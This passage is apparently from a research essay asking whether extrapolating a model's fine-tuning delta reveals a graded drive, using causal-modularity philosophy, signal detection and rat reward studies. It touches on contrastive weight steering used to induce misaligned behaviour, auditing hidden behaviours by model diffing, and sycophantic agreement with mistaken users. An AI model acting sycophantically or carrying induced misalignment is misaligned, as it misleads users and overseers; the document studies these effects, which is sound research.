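The log-probabilities of individual tokens, measured on a fixed set of reasoning texts written by the base model, also changed almost linearly over training. Tokens such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "earlier" and "alternatively" became less likely. If weights and log-probabilities both change almost linearly over training, the log-probabilities must be close to linear in the weights along that path, which is the condition for weight scaling and logit scaling to agree. The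 measurements don't cover text that only a strongly amplified model would write.

Wang and colleagues also examined why the curvature was so small. When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, training can change the output in three ways: changed weights act on the old input, old weights act on a changed input, and changed weights act on a changed input. The third produces the λ² term, and it was negligible in a representative layer. Most of the change in that layer's output came from old weights acting on a changed input, so scaling the update there worked mainly through computations the layer had before reinforcement learning. This is relevant to whether the update is a component that one can vary alone.

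They attribute the linearity to noise in the training signal. The algorithm rewards or penalises a whole answer, so a good step in a wrong solution is penalised too. Over many answers, these accidental effects mostly cancel, and the model drifts towards patterns that successful answers often share. Adding artificial noise to supervised fine-tuning supported this explanation, raising the median R² from 0.426 to as much as 0.582, though R² fell again when the noise became too strong. Changing the optimiser or skipping the demonstration stage made little difference.

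If the path is straight, researchers should be able to predict later checkpoints from earlier ones. Wang and colleagues drew a line through the weights at steps 0 and 300, extended it, and tested the resulting networks on AIME 2024. Accuracy rose until about step 900, which corresponds to λ = 3, and then fell. They attribute the decline to errors in the estimated slopes, which extrapolation multiplies. Curvature in the path would produce a similar decline, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the accuracy curve alone.

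Alternating real training with extrapolation limited the damage. A model trained in cycles of 20 real steps and 100 extrapolated ones passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, whereas ordinary training needed 1,100. Extrapolating the logits of two checkpoints, as in the logit-space rule, gave an average accuracy of 46.7% on four mathematics and programming tests, compared with 44.8% for the standard trained model. As in the earlier experiments with combined logits, scaling reproduced much of what more training would have done.

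*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) comes closer to reducing the update to a single adjustable number. Its method, RELEX, finds the one direction that best summarises the weight changes in the early training steps, fits a line to the model's progress along it and uses that line to predict later checkpoints. The predicted checkpoints matched the performance of full training. Adding more directions or fitting a curve instead of a line did not improve performance further.

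Even if one number describes the progress of training, it may not measure the strength of one motive, because a single direction in weight space can alter many behaviours at once. According to a theoretical analysis by Wang and colleagues, the training direction stays close to the average gradient of the base model's successful answers. That average includes whatever those answers have in common, such as layout, length and habits of checking, as well as the reasoning that made them correct. The preference-trained models had much the same problem with length.

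A single direction is also not enough for every kind of training. The weight-based method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the dominant direction of each matrix of weight differences, and it did poorly on models trained on transcripts.

### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

An experimenter can try to remove unwanted ingredients before scaling. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* proposes training two small fine-tunes of the same model, one to show a behaviour and the other to show its opposite, and subtracting one weight change from the other:

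direction = (θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = θ₊ − θ₋

Here θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two fine-tunes, and θ₀ are those of the original model. Adding a multiple of this direction to a model's weights should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it should weaken it. The paper uses this method, called contrastive weight steering, to reduce sycophancy and to induce misaligned behaviour.

Anything that both fine-tunes learned should largely cancel. If the sycophantic and non-sycophantic training answers are equally long and equally polite, the direction should contain little related to length or politeness. It will still contain every other systematic difference between the two sets of answers. For example, if the sycophantic answers all open with praise and the others don't, the direction would also push the model towards opening with praise.

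*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) applies a related idea to reinforcement learning for programming. It trains several models from the same checkpoint and dataset, varying only the maximum size of the inputs used to test their programs. Larger inputs expose slow programs, so they reward speed as well as correct output. The paper hypothesizes that moving from one model's weights toward another's trades correctness against efficiency, and that this may continue when extrapolating past either model. Because the models share a starting point and a dataset, the difference between them is easier to interpret than that between two separately developed chat models.

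*Steering language models with weight arithmetic*, a post about contrastive weight steering, reports some evidence that the effects of a contrastive direction generalise quite far to new situations, but says the limits are unclear. It also warns that the method may suppress only the kinds of misalignment that people can recognise, leaving subtler ones in place. The method's developers also describe a way to use these directions without scaling them. They measure the angle between a contrastive direction and the weight change from a new fine-tune, and expect the two to be more closely aligned if the new training has taught the same trait.

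*C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on making models refuse particular kinds of harmful request, compared contrastive weight steering with its own method, which edits only the weights in a circuit the experimenters had linked to refusal. For contrastive steering, they trained one add-on to refuse and another to comply, covering all the linear layers, and chose a scaling strength for each model and category of harm. At matched rates of refusing harmful requests, contrastive steering almost always refused significantly more harmless ones.

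A drive to prevent harm should distinguish at least roughly between harmful and harmless requests, whereas a general push towards refusing would not. The training in this experiment favoured a general push, because it scored the models only on set phrases of refusal or compliance. Better training data might give a more selective direction, so the result is evidence only about this direction. Only the harmless requests revealed the general push. A plot of harmful requests refused against scaling strength would, on its own, have looked like a growing concern about harm.

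### Scaling the fine-tuning component inside the layers

Nuti and colleagues apply the coefficient at a third place, between the parameters and the final logits. At each layer, their scaled model computes

next state = current state + pretrained layer's output + λ × (tuned layer's output − pretrained layer's output)

and both layers receive the same current state. (They write α for this coefficient, with α = 1 at the tuned model.) The three methods treat the base model's computation differently.

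| What λ multiplies | Base model's computation for the next token |
|---|---|
| Difference in logits | Runs as it would alone |
| Difference in layer outputs | Keeps its weights but receives altered states |
| Difference in parameters | Receives altered states, and the scaled update changes its weights |

The pretrained part of the layer-wise formula depends on the current state, which earlier layers have changed, so raising λ also changes what the pretrained layers contribute. Nuti and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the final states of the tuned and pretrained models can diverge, and this limit grows exponentially with the number of layers. The actual divergence may be far smaller, but the limit does not rule out large effects from small components.

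They tested 23 personality traits and political or religious views, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions on each, and set the coefficient λ to seven values from 0.75 to 1.25. In most of the models they plotted, agreement with Christian beliefs rose gradually with λ, and many other traits showed similar patterns. The range was too narrow to look for thresholds at large coefficients. They scored each answer only as matching the trait or not, so the gradual curve may reflect the mixture of questions, as with the benchmark scores discussed earlier.

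To see how much control this gave, the researchers chose the best coefficient for each trait on part of the questions and tested it on the rest. Coefficients chosen to raise agreement increased the average by 1.55 to 5.18%, depending on the model, and those chosen to lower it reduced the average by 2.80 to 25.24%. If a single setting controlled all these traits, there would be no need to choose a coefficient for each.

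Extrapolation also changed models' abilities. On MMLU, a collection of 57 multiple-choice exams, choosing the coefficient separately for each subject produced significant gains in 71% of them. The average gains ranged from 1.03 to 2.69% and tended to be larger in the humanities and social sciences. An experimenter who raised λ to study a religious belief would therefore also change how well the model answered exam questions.

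Nuti and colleagues also found that the internal difference and the difference in output can move in opposite directions. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts containing more and more examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question. At first, adding examples brought the final states of the tuned and pretrained models closer together, while the fine-tuning component inside the tuned model grew relative to the pretraining component. A large fine-tuning component can therefore have a small effect on the answer, and its size does not indicate how strongly the model's behaviour will respond to λ.

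## Whether the delta is independently manipulable

The first premise of the argument for a drive is that changing λ changes only what fine-tuning added and leaves the rest of the model working as before. Philosophers of causation and experimental psychologists have worked out what this independence requires, and being able to multiply the delta by λ is far from enough.

### Modularity and the objection to it

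A causal model describes a system with one equation for each variable, which gives that variable's value in terms of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that the computer scientist Judea Pearl treats each equation as an autonomous mechanism, meaning that one can disrupt it without disrupting the others. Intervening on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

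Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, also tie causation to manipulation and argue from a principle they call modularity. According to *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006), they state this principle in terms of "arrow-breaking" interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. If a tuned model were modular in this way, an experimenter could change the part that fine-tuning added without changing how any other part responds to its inputs.

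Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, denies that all causal systems are modular. Her example is a toaster whose lever pushes the rack open and also breaks the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so it can't be moved separately, yet the lever still causes it to move. She adds that if all causal systems were modular, it would seem impossible to build a bomb that nobody could defuse. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, accept that her comments exposed gaps in their argument, and they reconstruct it.

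Cartwright later made the same point about a carburettor, where the shape of one chamber fixes several causal relationships at once. Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, replies that changing one equation is a symbolic operation and doesn't imply that anyone can make the change physically. He also argues that one can often override an equation without changing what it shares with others. For example, the same gravity acts on two falling objects, but a hand can stop one by adding an opposing force while the other keeps falling.

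Neither position helps the argument for a drive. If Cartwright is right, a model could have a real drive that nobody can vary alone, so the first premise could be false even if the drive exists. If Pearl is right, anyone may put a coefficient in front of one term of an equation, but that isn't evidence that the term corresponds to a physical part.

### Separate modifiability

Psychologists face a similar problem when they try to divide a mental process into parts that they cannot observe directly. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, counts two parts as modules if it is possible to change each without changing the other. Suppose an experimenter has a measure of part A, a measure of part B, and two experimental factors, F and G. Good evidence for two modules consists of four findings:

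- F changes the measure of A.
- F does not change the measure of B.
- G changes the measure of B.
- G does not change the measure of A.

The first two findings are not enough, because the measure of B might be too insensitive to change under any conditions. Showing that G changes it removes this doubt. The fourth finding is evidence that B can change without A. Sternberg suggests the term "partial modularity" for cases where F changes both measures but G changes only the measure of B, since A may influence B but not the reverse.

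Sternberg adds several conditions that matter for λ. A factor should change how the existing processes run, without adding, removing or replacing any. One process may take its data from another and still be separate, as long as the way it handles the data stays the same. Experimenters should not conclude that a measure is unchanged when their data are too imprecise to detect a change. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If raising λ lowered the true score by 5 points, a comparison of two independent samples of that size would usually miss the drop.

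### Interventions that change several causes at once

Suppose the proposed cause is the strength of a drive to agree with the user, the effect is the rate of agreement, and the experimenter intervenes by changing λ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Woodward's four conditions for an intervention, from his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*.

| Condition | Does changing λ meet it? |
|---|---|
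| The intervention alone determines the cause | Probably not, since the prompt could also affect a drive |
| It affects the outcome only through that cause | Unknown, since the delta may also favour phrases that lead to agreement |
| Nothing that influences the intervention affects the outcome by another route | Yes, if the experimenter chooses λ in advance |
| Other causes of the outcome stay as they were | Doubtful, since the same delta can change length and accuracy |

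Failing the first condition does little harm. It makes the intervention "soft", meaning that it adds an influence without removing the existing ones. For example, an experiment that gives people random amounts of extra income can still be informative even though they keep their other income.

The second and fourth conditions raise more serious problems. The encyclopedia gives the example of a drug that has no chemical effect on recovery, but giving it to patients still raises the recovery rate through a placebo effect. Similarly, scaling the delta could increase agreement by strengthening a habit of opening with "You're right", without acting through a separate drive to agree.

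Philosophers call an intervention that changes several variables at once fat-handed. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both fat-handed and soft, and that researchers lack the conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from them. An experimenter can rerun the same language model on the same prompt at a different λ, which holds far more fixed than is possible with a person, but this doesn't separate the things that λ itself changes.

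*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses a related problem with total cholesterol. The total includes HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which contributes to it. Two people with the same total can therefore have very different risks, and the effect of raising the total depends on which component rises. A delta that combines agreement, verbosity and better reasoning has the same problem, because a curve for agreement doesn't show which component was responsible.

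### In logit space, λ weights two complete models

When a program combines logits, the base model's contribution seems to stay fixed while λ varies. The same sum can be written in three ways:

scaled logits = base + λ × (tuned − base)

scaled logits = tuned + (λ − 1) × (tuned − base)

scaled logits = (1 − λ) × base + λ × tuned

As λ changes, the base term is constant in the first line, the tuned term is constant in the second, and the coefficients on both models' logits change in the third. At λ = 2, the program subtracts the base logits from twice the tuned logits. All three lines give the same probabilities, so the base term is constant in the first only because of how the terms are grouped, not because of anything found about the tuned model.

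The experimenter manipulates an ensemble, a combination of the outputs of two complete networks. Changing λ doesn't change any weight in either network or, for a given text, any internal state. This is clearest in the second line, where the tuned network runs normally and the program then adds something to its output, much as Pearl's hand adds a force to a falling object. Adding to the tuned model's logits doesn't reveal a delta inside the network, just as stopping the object doesn't reveal a part inside it that produces gravity.

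Any two models with a common vocabulary can be combined in this way. The procedure would work equally well on models that different companies had trained from scratch, even though neither model would be the other with something added.

Changing λ changes the text the ensemble writes, which in turn changes the base model's later predictions because it has to continue from that text. By Sternberg's standard, this does not count against the first premise, because only the base model's input has changed, not how it handles input.

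One reply to the ensemble objection is that a component can be functional without having a location. Sternberg distinguishes functional processes, which psychologists infer from behaviour, from the neural processes that carry them out. This is a fair point about components in general, but a functional component of the tuned model would still have to take part in that model's computation, and the subtraction takes place outside it.

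Another reply is that Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained small models, each a single network, to copy the ensemble's scaled distributions. This does not show that the original tuned model had an adjustable part, because the copies may produce those distributions in a quite different way.

Pearl's discussion of smoking suggests a better reply. A law can ban cigarette advertising but can't simply stop people smoking. Scientists can still define the effect of smoking on cancer, and sometimes estimate it indirectly from experiments that are possible. By analogy, the delta could be a legitimate cause even if nobody can change it directly.

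But smoking is something people do, with causes of its own, whereas the delta is by definition the tuned logits minus the base logits. If the base model stays the same, doubling the delta requires replacing the tuned model with one that gives different outputs. An equation that defines a difference between two models doesn't describe a mechanism in either.

The preference-trained layer that Zhu, Zhang and Wang added to existing models comes closest to a separate physical part. It contains all the new parameters, and bypassing it restores the original model exactly. But it affects the answer only through the inherited layers that process its output. Scaling its effect in Qwen2.5 7B improved first answers but damaged follow-up answers, so a physically separate part can still do several things.

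### In weight space, λ changes the whole update

Scaling the parameters avoids the ensemble objection because the result is a single network, but λ changes every weight that fine-tuning changed. The base weights appear in the formula as θ₀, but the network computes only with the sum of θ₀ and the scaled delta.

Even fine-tunes that change different weights need not make independent contributions. Take the earlier network that multiplies an input of 1 by weights of 2 and 3. Suppose that one fine-tune raises only the first weight, by 0.2, and another raises only the second, by 0.3. With a separate coefficient for each, the logit is

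(2 + 0.2λ₁) × (3 + 0.3λ₂) = 6 + 0.6λ₁ + 0.6λ₂ + 0.06λ₁λ₂

Raising λ₁ by 1 adds 0.6 to the logit when λ₂ is 0 and 0.9 when λ₂ is 5. An experimenter can set the two coefficients independently, but the effect of each depends on the other's value.

Large coefficients can also break Sternberg's rule against adding processes. In the earlier example of a unit with an activation threshold, raising λ above 3 switched on a computation that neither the base nor the tuned model used. A behaviour that appears only above λ = 3 in that example is not a stronger version of anything fine-tuning produced.

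One could again defend the premise with Sternberg's allowance for changed inputs. In the layer that Wang, Liu and colleagues examined, most of the change in output came from old weights acting on a changed input, so one could say that the inherited machinery was intact and only its input had changed. That may be right for small changes, but it also means that much of the new behaviour came from the inherited machinery, which makes it harder to attribute the behaviour to a separate component that training installed.

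### Another reference gives another delta

The delta also depends on which model one subtracts. Suppose a developer trains a model in the same stages as Olmo 3 and, after each stage, measures the log-odds that it agrees with a mistaken user on one prompt. The log-odds are −2 after pretraining, −1 after training on demonstrations, 1 after preference training and 0.5 after reinforcement learning, so the finished model agrees 62% of the time. The table shows the effect of doubling "what fine-tuning added" to it.

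| Reference model | Delta of the finished model | Log-odds at λ = 2 | Agreement at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | +2.5 | 3.0 | 95% |
| After demonstrations | +1.5 | 2.0 | 88% |
| After preference training | −0.5 | 0.0 | 50% |

The finished model is the same in every row. With either of the first two references, doubling the delta makes the model agree more, and with the third it makes the model agree less. All three curves are smooth. If scaling revealed a drive inside the finished model, that model would need to contain both a drive to agree and a drive to disagree, and the experimenter's choice of reference would determine which one appeared.

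The choice of reference is more constrained in weight space, since extrapolation did not work for several of the model pairs that Zheng and colleagues tried. But any checkpoint saved during preference training could replace the starting one as the reference, so the delta still depends on that choice, though less strongly.

The model immediately before a training stage is the right reference for identifying what that stage caused, because the developer could have stopped there. Comparing the models before and after the stage justifies saying that preference training made the model agree more.

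However, it doesn't follow that preference training created a separate part. A blacksmith can harden a blade by heating and cooling it, and can vary the treatment to make it harder or softer. The hardness has its own causal history and comes in degrees, but it isn't a separate part of the blade. Counting drives by their causal history would also give too many. If the developer saved a checkpoint halfway through preference training, each half would have its own causes and its own delta, but few people would conclude that the model had acquired two drives.

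The defender can also point to the agreement between scaled and retrained models, which shows that λ corresponds to something real, the strength of training. Random noise added to the logits would not predict the result of a new training run. But the strength of training is itself a fat-handed variable, because one reward can combine several preferences. λ could therefore predict the results of retraining accurately and still change several tendencies at once.

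### What a double dissociation would look like

The best defence of the premise would be an experiment that met Sternberg's criterion, in which λ changed one process but not another, and a second factor did the reverse. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. A double dissociation between benchmarks, in which a preference delta changed agreement but not mathematics and a mathematics delta did the reverse, would be weaker evidence. Sternberg considers this kind of evidence weaker because the two tasks involve different complex processes, and comparing them generally doesn't show whether either process has separately modifiable parts.

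A better experiment would divide a single task. Suppose a user makes many claims, half of them true and half false, and the model either agrees or disagrees. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate perception from decision, offers two measures that can be calculated from the same answers. One is discriminability, d′, which reflects how well the model tells true claims from false ones:

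d′ = z(rate of agreeing with true claims) − z(rate of agreeing with false claims)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The other measure is bias, the overall readiness to agree, which depends on the sum of the two z values. The table gives four invented results. In the sharpening row, the base model's assumed probability of agreeing doesn't vary among true claims or among false ones.

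| Model | Agrees with true claims | Agrees with false claims | Average agreement | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 30% | 55% | 1.37 |
| Delta that changes only bias | 91% | 49% | 70% | 1.37 |
| Delta that makes the model less accurate | 80% | 60% | 70% | 0.59 |
| Sharpening that squares the probabilities | 94% | 16% | 55% | 2.58 |

Average agreement alone would not distinguish the second row from the third, although only the second fits a separate tendency to agree. For a double dissociation, raising λ would have to change bias but not d′, and another factor, perhaps adding relevant evidence to the prompt, would have to change d′ but not bias. The experimenter should test every combination of λ and evidence, because Sternberg expects the independence to hold generally, not just at one setting. The experimenter should also check that the two measures are pure, since d′ could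 change for reasons unrelated to the model's ability to recognise true claims.

Passing this test would support the first premise, but it would not establish a drive, because a verbal habit could also change bias without affecting d′.

Showing only that the effects of two coefficients add up would be much less informative. If a program adds two scaled deltas to the base logits, the log-odds between two tokens are

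base log-odds + λ₁ × effect of delta 1 + λ₂ × effect of delta 2

The effects are additive by construction, even if both deltas are random numbers. In *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, a comment on a later article by Sternberg, Henson (2011) warns more generally that two factors can have additive effects on one measure even with a single module, because that module may respond to a weighted sum of the factors. Additivity is not automatic in weight space, as the two-weight network showed, so if we found it there, we would at least know that the two updates interact little.

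### How close the reported results come

None of the sweeps by Zheng and colleagues, Nuti and colleagues, or Zhu, Zhang and Wang crossed λ with a second factor chosen to change only a different process. The sweeps can therefore supply at most half of a double dissociation, and much of what they found is evidence against even that half. Varying λ changed length along with quality in Zheng and colleagues' sweep, exam results along with stated religious beliefs in Nuti and colleagues', and mathematics scores along with TruthfulQA scores in Zhu, Zhang and Wang's.

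Henson describes a pattern called a "reversed association", which can be evidence for more than one module even when only one factor is varied. Two measures rise or fall together between two levels of the factor, then move in opposite directions between the next two. One module could not produce this pattern if each measure always rose, or always fell, with the module's output. Zhu, Zhang and Wang's results for Llama 3.1 8B show this pattern. TruthfulQA scores rose throughout, while mathematics scores rose and then fell.

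This is evidence that λ was not just increasing one quality that improves both scores, but it is weak evidence about the number of modules. Suppose three tokens have base probabilities of 80%, 18% and 2%, and deltas of 0, 2 and 4. As λ increases from 0 to 1 to 2, the second token's probability goes from 18% to 41% to 14%, while the third's goes from 2% to 34% to 85%. A single coefficient on a single delta produces this reversed association because tokens compete for probability, and the third token's growth eventually reduces the second's share. A single drive that helps a model up to a point and then becomes too strong could produce the same pattern in benchmark scores.

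*C-ΔΘ* comes closest to showing a selective effect. Its circuit-based method strengthened refusal of harmful requests and affected harmless ones less than contrastive weight steering did. The result was not a double dissociation, because the experiment had no second factor that changed only refusals of harmless requests. The selectivity also came from choosing which weights to edit, not from scaling a whole update.

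## What would show a graded drive

The argument's third premise is that a component is a separate drive if varying it alone changes behaviour by degrees. Experiments in which rats press a lever for a reward provide a counterexample. An experimenter can hang a weight on the lever and vary only that weight, and the rats will press less as it gets heavier, but nobody would call the weight a drive. The delta does not seem to meet the standard of independence, but even a component that did would need to do more than change behaviour by degrees to count as a separate drive.

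### A drive links many causes to many behaviours

Psychologists who use the concept usually treat a drive as an intervening variable, inferred from what happens to an animal and what the animal then does. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* defines a drive by one set of operations that establishes it, such as withholding food for a stated number of hours, and another that measures certain classes of behaviour.

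The psychologist Neal Miller defended intermediate variables such as thirst because they can reduce the number of relationships a theory needs. Going without water, eating dry food and receiving an injection of salt solution can each make a rat press a lever for water more often, drink more and tolerate a more bitter taste. Connecting each cause directly to each behaviour takes nine relationships, while connecting them through thirst takes six, three leading into thirst and three leading out. A dose-response curve has only one cause, λ, and one behaviour, the rate of agreement, so an intermediate variable turns one relationship into two and explains nothing extra.

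Inferring a drive from behaviour also risks circularity. Schultheiss and Wirth (2018) give the example of explaining aggressive behaviour by an aggression drive when the only evidence for the drive is that behaviour. It would be just as circular to explain a model's agreement by a drive to agree and then cite the agreement as evidence of the drive.

If one state produces all the behaviours, as in Miller's scheme, two causes that lead to equal drinking should also lead to equal lever pressing. The ethologist Robert Hinde objected to unitary drives partly because different measures of a supposedly single drive often gave conflicting results. An experimenter could apply the same check to a language model by raising agreement once with λ and once with a prompt asking for agreeableness. If both work through one drive, settings that give equal rates of verbal agreement should also make the model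 equally lenient when it marks the user's essay.

Kent Berridge's review *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004) evaluates the concepts of drive, homeostasis and incentive motivation, among others. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, psychologists from 1900 to the 1970s typically thought of a drive as an unpleasant state, such as hunger, that motivates an animal to reduce it. The graded drive here need not be unpleasant.

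### Desire and its strength

Philosophers disagree about whether a consistent behavioural tendency is enough to count as a desire. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* starts from the formula that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. On that formula, a delta that makes a model slightly more likely to agree with users gives it a weak desire to agree, and scaling the delta by a larger λ strengthens that desire.

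The formula probably counts too many things as desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the objection that a woman with a tendency to stutter would count as desiring to stutter. A common fix is to require that one be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* will bring about the end. A model's habit of opening replies with "You're right" fails this requirement if it persists when the phrase no longer serves any purpose. A tuned model that switched to whatever would make the user feel supported might meet the requirement, if one is willing to credit the model with something like beliefs.

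Even the repaired version has a problem, which the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault may become disposed to serve that way without wanting to. Some philosophers therefore add that a desire must have the *function* of producing its own satisfaction. Preference training might give a tendency such a function, because it strengthens whatever earns reward. But it would also strengthen a rewarded phrase, so we can't tell from the training history alone which end, if any, the tendency serves.

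On Timothy Schroeder's view, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, so even a consistent tilt in a model's output would not be enough to count as a desire. On holistic theories, a desire has a sufficient number of typical features, such as pleasure, attention and action, and a tilt supplies at most one. On the dispositional view, a desire need not be a separate part of whatever has it, so someone who holds that view could accept that fine-tuning produced a graded desire and still reject the conclusion that it installed a separate drive.

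According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one desire is usually said to be stronger than another if, all else being equal, the agent would act on it when they believe they can satisfy either but not both. A curve for agreement alone doesn't test such a choice. The encyclopedia also notes that a person may be less disposed to help a child when sleepy without caring any less about the child's welfare. Similarly, the coefficient λ could change how much a preference influences the output without changing the preference. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* argues that felt intensity, evaluation and motivational force are separate dimensions of strength and that none is privileged; λ would measure at most motivational force.

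### Reward sensitivity and temperature

Psychologists face the same ambiguity between sharpening and preference when they model choice. In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) studied why people with anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, respond less to rewards. They reanalysed 392 sessions of a task in which participants saw a cartoon face without a mouth, then the mouth for a tenth of a second, and judged whether the mouth was long or short. Correct answers were rewarded 75% of the time for one length and 30% for the other, so participants who were unsure could expect more rewards if they chose the better-rewarded length.

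They fitted a learning model to every choice. If we add an inverse temperature β to a simplified version of it, the log-odds of pressing one key over the other are

β × (γ × instruction + ρ × learned reward)

where "instruction" reflects which key is correct, γ is the weight the participant gives to it, and ρ is reward sensitivity. Someone with β = 1, γ = 4 and ρ = 2 makes exactly the same choices as someone with β = 2, γ = 2 and ρ = 1. The instruction term doesn't help, because its weight is also unknown and can absorb any change in β. Huys and colleagues state that their task cannot separate the two explanations, so a person who cares less about rewards could look like one who chooses more randomly.

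Their main result was that people with more anhedonic depression had lower reward sensitivity. Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, describe the same result as evidence of a higher temperature, and call value and temperature "two sides of the same coin". *Neurocomputational training to boost reward learning and sensitivity in anhedonic individuals* treats the inverse temperature as a measure of reward maximisation. It reports that the inverse temperature rose by 1.13 after real training and 0.23 after sham training.

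Temperature can also change how visible a fixed preference is. Robinson and Chase simulated 10,000 people choosing between a sure 50 cents and an even chance of a dollar, varying their attitude to risk and their temperature. Attitude to risk strongly predicted the choices (t = 68) and temperature alone had little effect (t = −2), but the interaction between them was almost as strong as the effect of attitude (t = −63). At high temperatures, people chose nearly at random whatever their attitude to risk. In a language model, sharpening could make an existing preference more visible without strengthening it relative to the model's other preferences.

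Fitted parameters can also trade off in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* found that among depressed participants, greater anhedonia was associated with *higher* sensitivity to outcomes and a lower learning rate. The association disappeared when the analysis included people without depression. Huys and colleagues had found that a change in one of these parameters can partly compensate for a change in the other, so the opposite results don't necessarily mean that the underlying motives were opposite.

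What would break the tie is another term in the equation whose size is known in advance. People do not come with one, but a fine-tuned model does. For any two replies,

tuned log-odds = (1 + c) × base log-odds + difference in R

where, as before, c is the strength of sharpening and R is the residual tilt. A program can read the base log-odds exactly, so two neutral replies, on which the trained trait has no bearing, give c by the odds test described earlier. R for the other replies then follows. Several neutral pairs provide a check, since they should all give the same value of c. If they don't, the delta contains more than one sharpening exponent and one tilt towards the trait.

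### Varying cost as well as strength

Researchers who study brain stimulation have had to separate how much an animal wants a reward from how easily it can respond. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) reviews experiments in which rats press a lever to receive electrical pulses in a bundle of nerve fibres. Their rate of pressing follows an S-curve as the pulse frequency rises.

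A drug might increase lever pressing by making the pulses more rewarding or by making the lever seem easier to press. *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act* points out that measuring at a single frequency cannot tell these explanations apart. The size of the change also depends on the frequency chosen. In the paper's illustration, a drug that greatly increases pressing at 40 pulses per second has much less effect at 70, where pressing is already near its maximum. Comparing two language models at a single λ has the same problems.

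The curve-shift method measures the whole curve with and without the drug. Its proponents held that a sideways shift reflects a change in how effective the reward is, and that a change in height reflects a change in the capacity to respond. But adding weight to the lever changes the height and also shifts the curve sideways, even though the reward stays the same.

Peter Shizgal's group therefore also varied the total time rats had to hold down a lever to earn each burst of stimulation. Plotting the share of time the rats spent working against both required hold time and pulse frequency gives a surface called the reward mountain. A drug that blocks the dopamine transporter reliably moved the mountain along the hold-time axis in 7 of 10 rats, and pimozide, which blocks dopamine receptors, did so in 5 of 6. Neither drug reliably moved it along the frequency axis in any rat. A two-dimensional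 graph shows only what *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* calls the silhouette of the surface, so a shift along the hold-time axis can look like a change in sensitivity to the pulses.

A shift of the mountain along the cost axis could still come from a change in perceived effort, in the value of resting or grooming, or in a multiplier on the reward. But measuring the mountain removes an ambiguity that remains in the λ sweeps by Liu, Zheng and Zhu and their colleagues, which did not vary the behaviour's cost.

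The evidence that these rats are motivated also includes much more than an S-curve. They run uphill over hurdles and endure shocks from an electrified grid to get the stimulation. In one experiment, thirsty rats that had just received free stimulation chose the arm of a maze that led to more of it, while those that had waited a long time chose the arm with water. Pallikaras and Shizgal regard energising behaviour and directing it as the two defining characteristics of motivation. A curve for one behaviour could at most be evidence of energising.

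### An experiment with three possible outcomes

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether preference training gave a model a graded drive to side with the user. In the main task, the user makes a mistaken claim and the model chooses among four complete replies, which agree, disagree, ask for a source or say that it is unsure. The experimenter adds up each reply's token log-probabilities under the base and tuned models, then normalises over the four. Because it scores complete replies, the test also covers the sharpening of whole answers. In other tasks, the model can side with the user in other ways, such as giving an essay a high mark or passing along the one source that supports the claim.

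The three explanations make these predictions.

| Test | Sharpening | Tilt without a drive | Graded drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the tuned model with the base model at equal entropy | Same choices | More agreement | More agreement |
| Scale the two parts of the delta separately | No tilt left to scale | Tilt raises agreement | Tilt raises agreement |
| Odds between the two neutral replies | Raised to a power | Unchanged | Unchanged |
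| Compare with control deltas | A control with the same exponent has the same effect | Larger effect than controls where the favoured wording fits | Larger effect than controls in every task |
| Find the cost that stops the model agreeing | Stays the same as λ rises | Rises only where the favoured wording fits | Rises by similar amounts in every task |
| Block the usual means | No substitute | No substitute | Another means becomes more likely relative to neutral actions |

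The first three tests can rule out pure sharpening but cannot distinguish a drive from another kind of tilt.

### Separating the exponent from the tilt

Suppose the base model's probabilities are 50% for disagreeing, 20% for agreeing, 24% for requesting a source and 6% for expressing uncertainty. The last two replies are neutral, and the odds between them are 4 to 1. In the tuned model, those odds are 8 to 1. Since 8 is 4 raised to the power 1.5, c is 0.5.

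With c known, the experimenter can scale the two parts independently:

log-probability = a × log base + t × R − constant

Here a is the exponent on the base model and t multiplies the tilt, R. Ordinary scaling changes them together, with a = 1 + λc and t = λ. They can be set separately without extra training, because R equals log tuned − (1 + c) × log base, apart from a constant. The results below assume that the tilt multiplies the weight of agreement by 4.

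| Setting | a | t | Agreement | Odds of neutral replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 0 | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| Tuned model (λ = 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 42% | 8 to 1 |
| Ordinary scaling (λ = 2) | 2 | 2 | 67% | 16 to 1 |
| Sharpening only | 2 | 0 | 11% | 16 to 1 |
| Tilt only | 1 | 2 | 80% | 4 to 1 |

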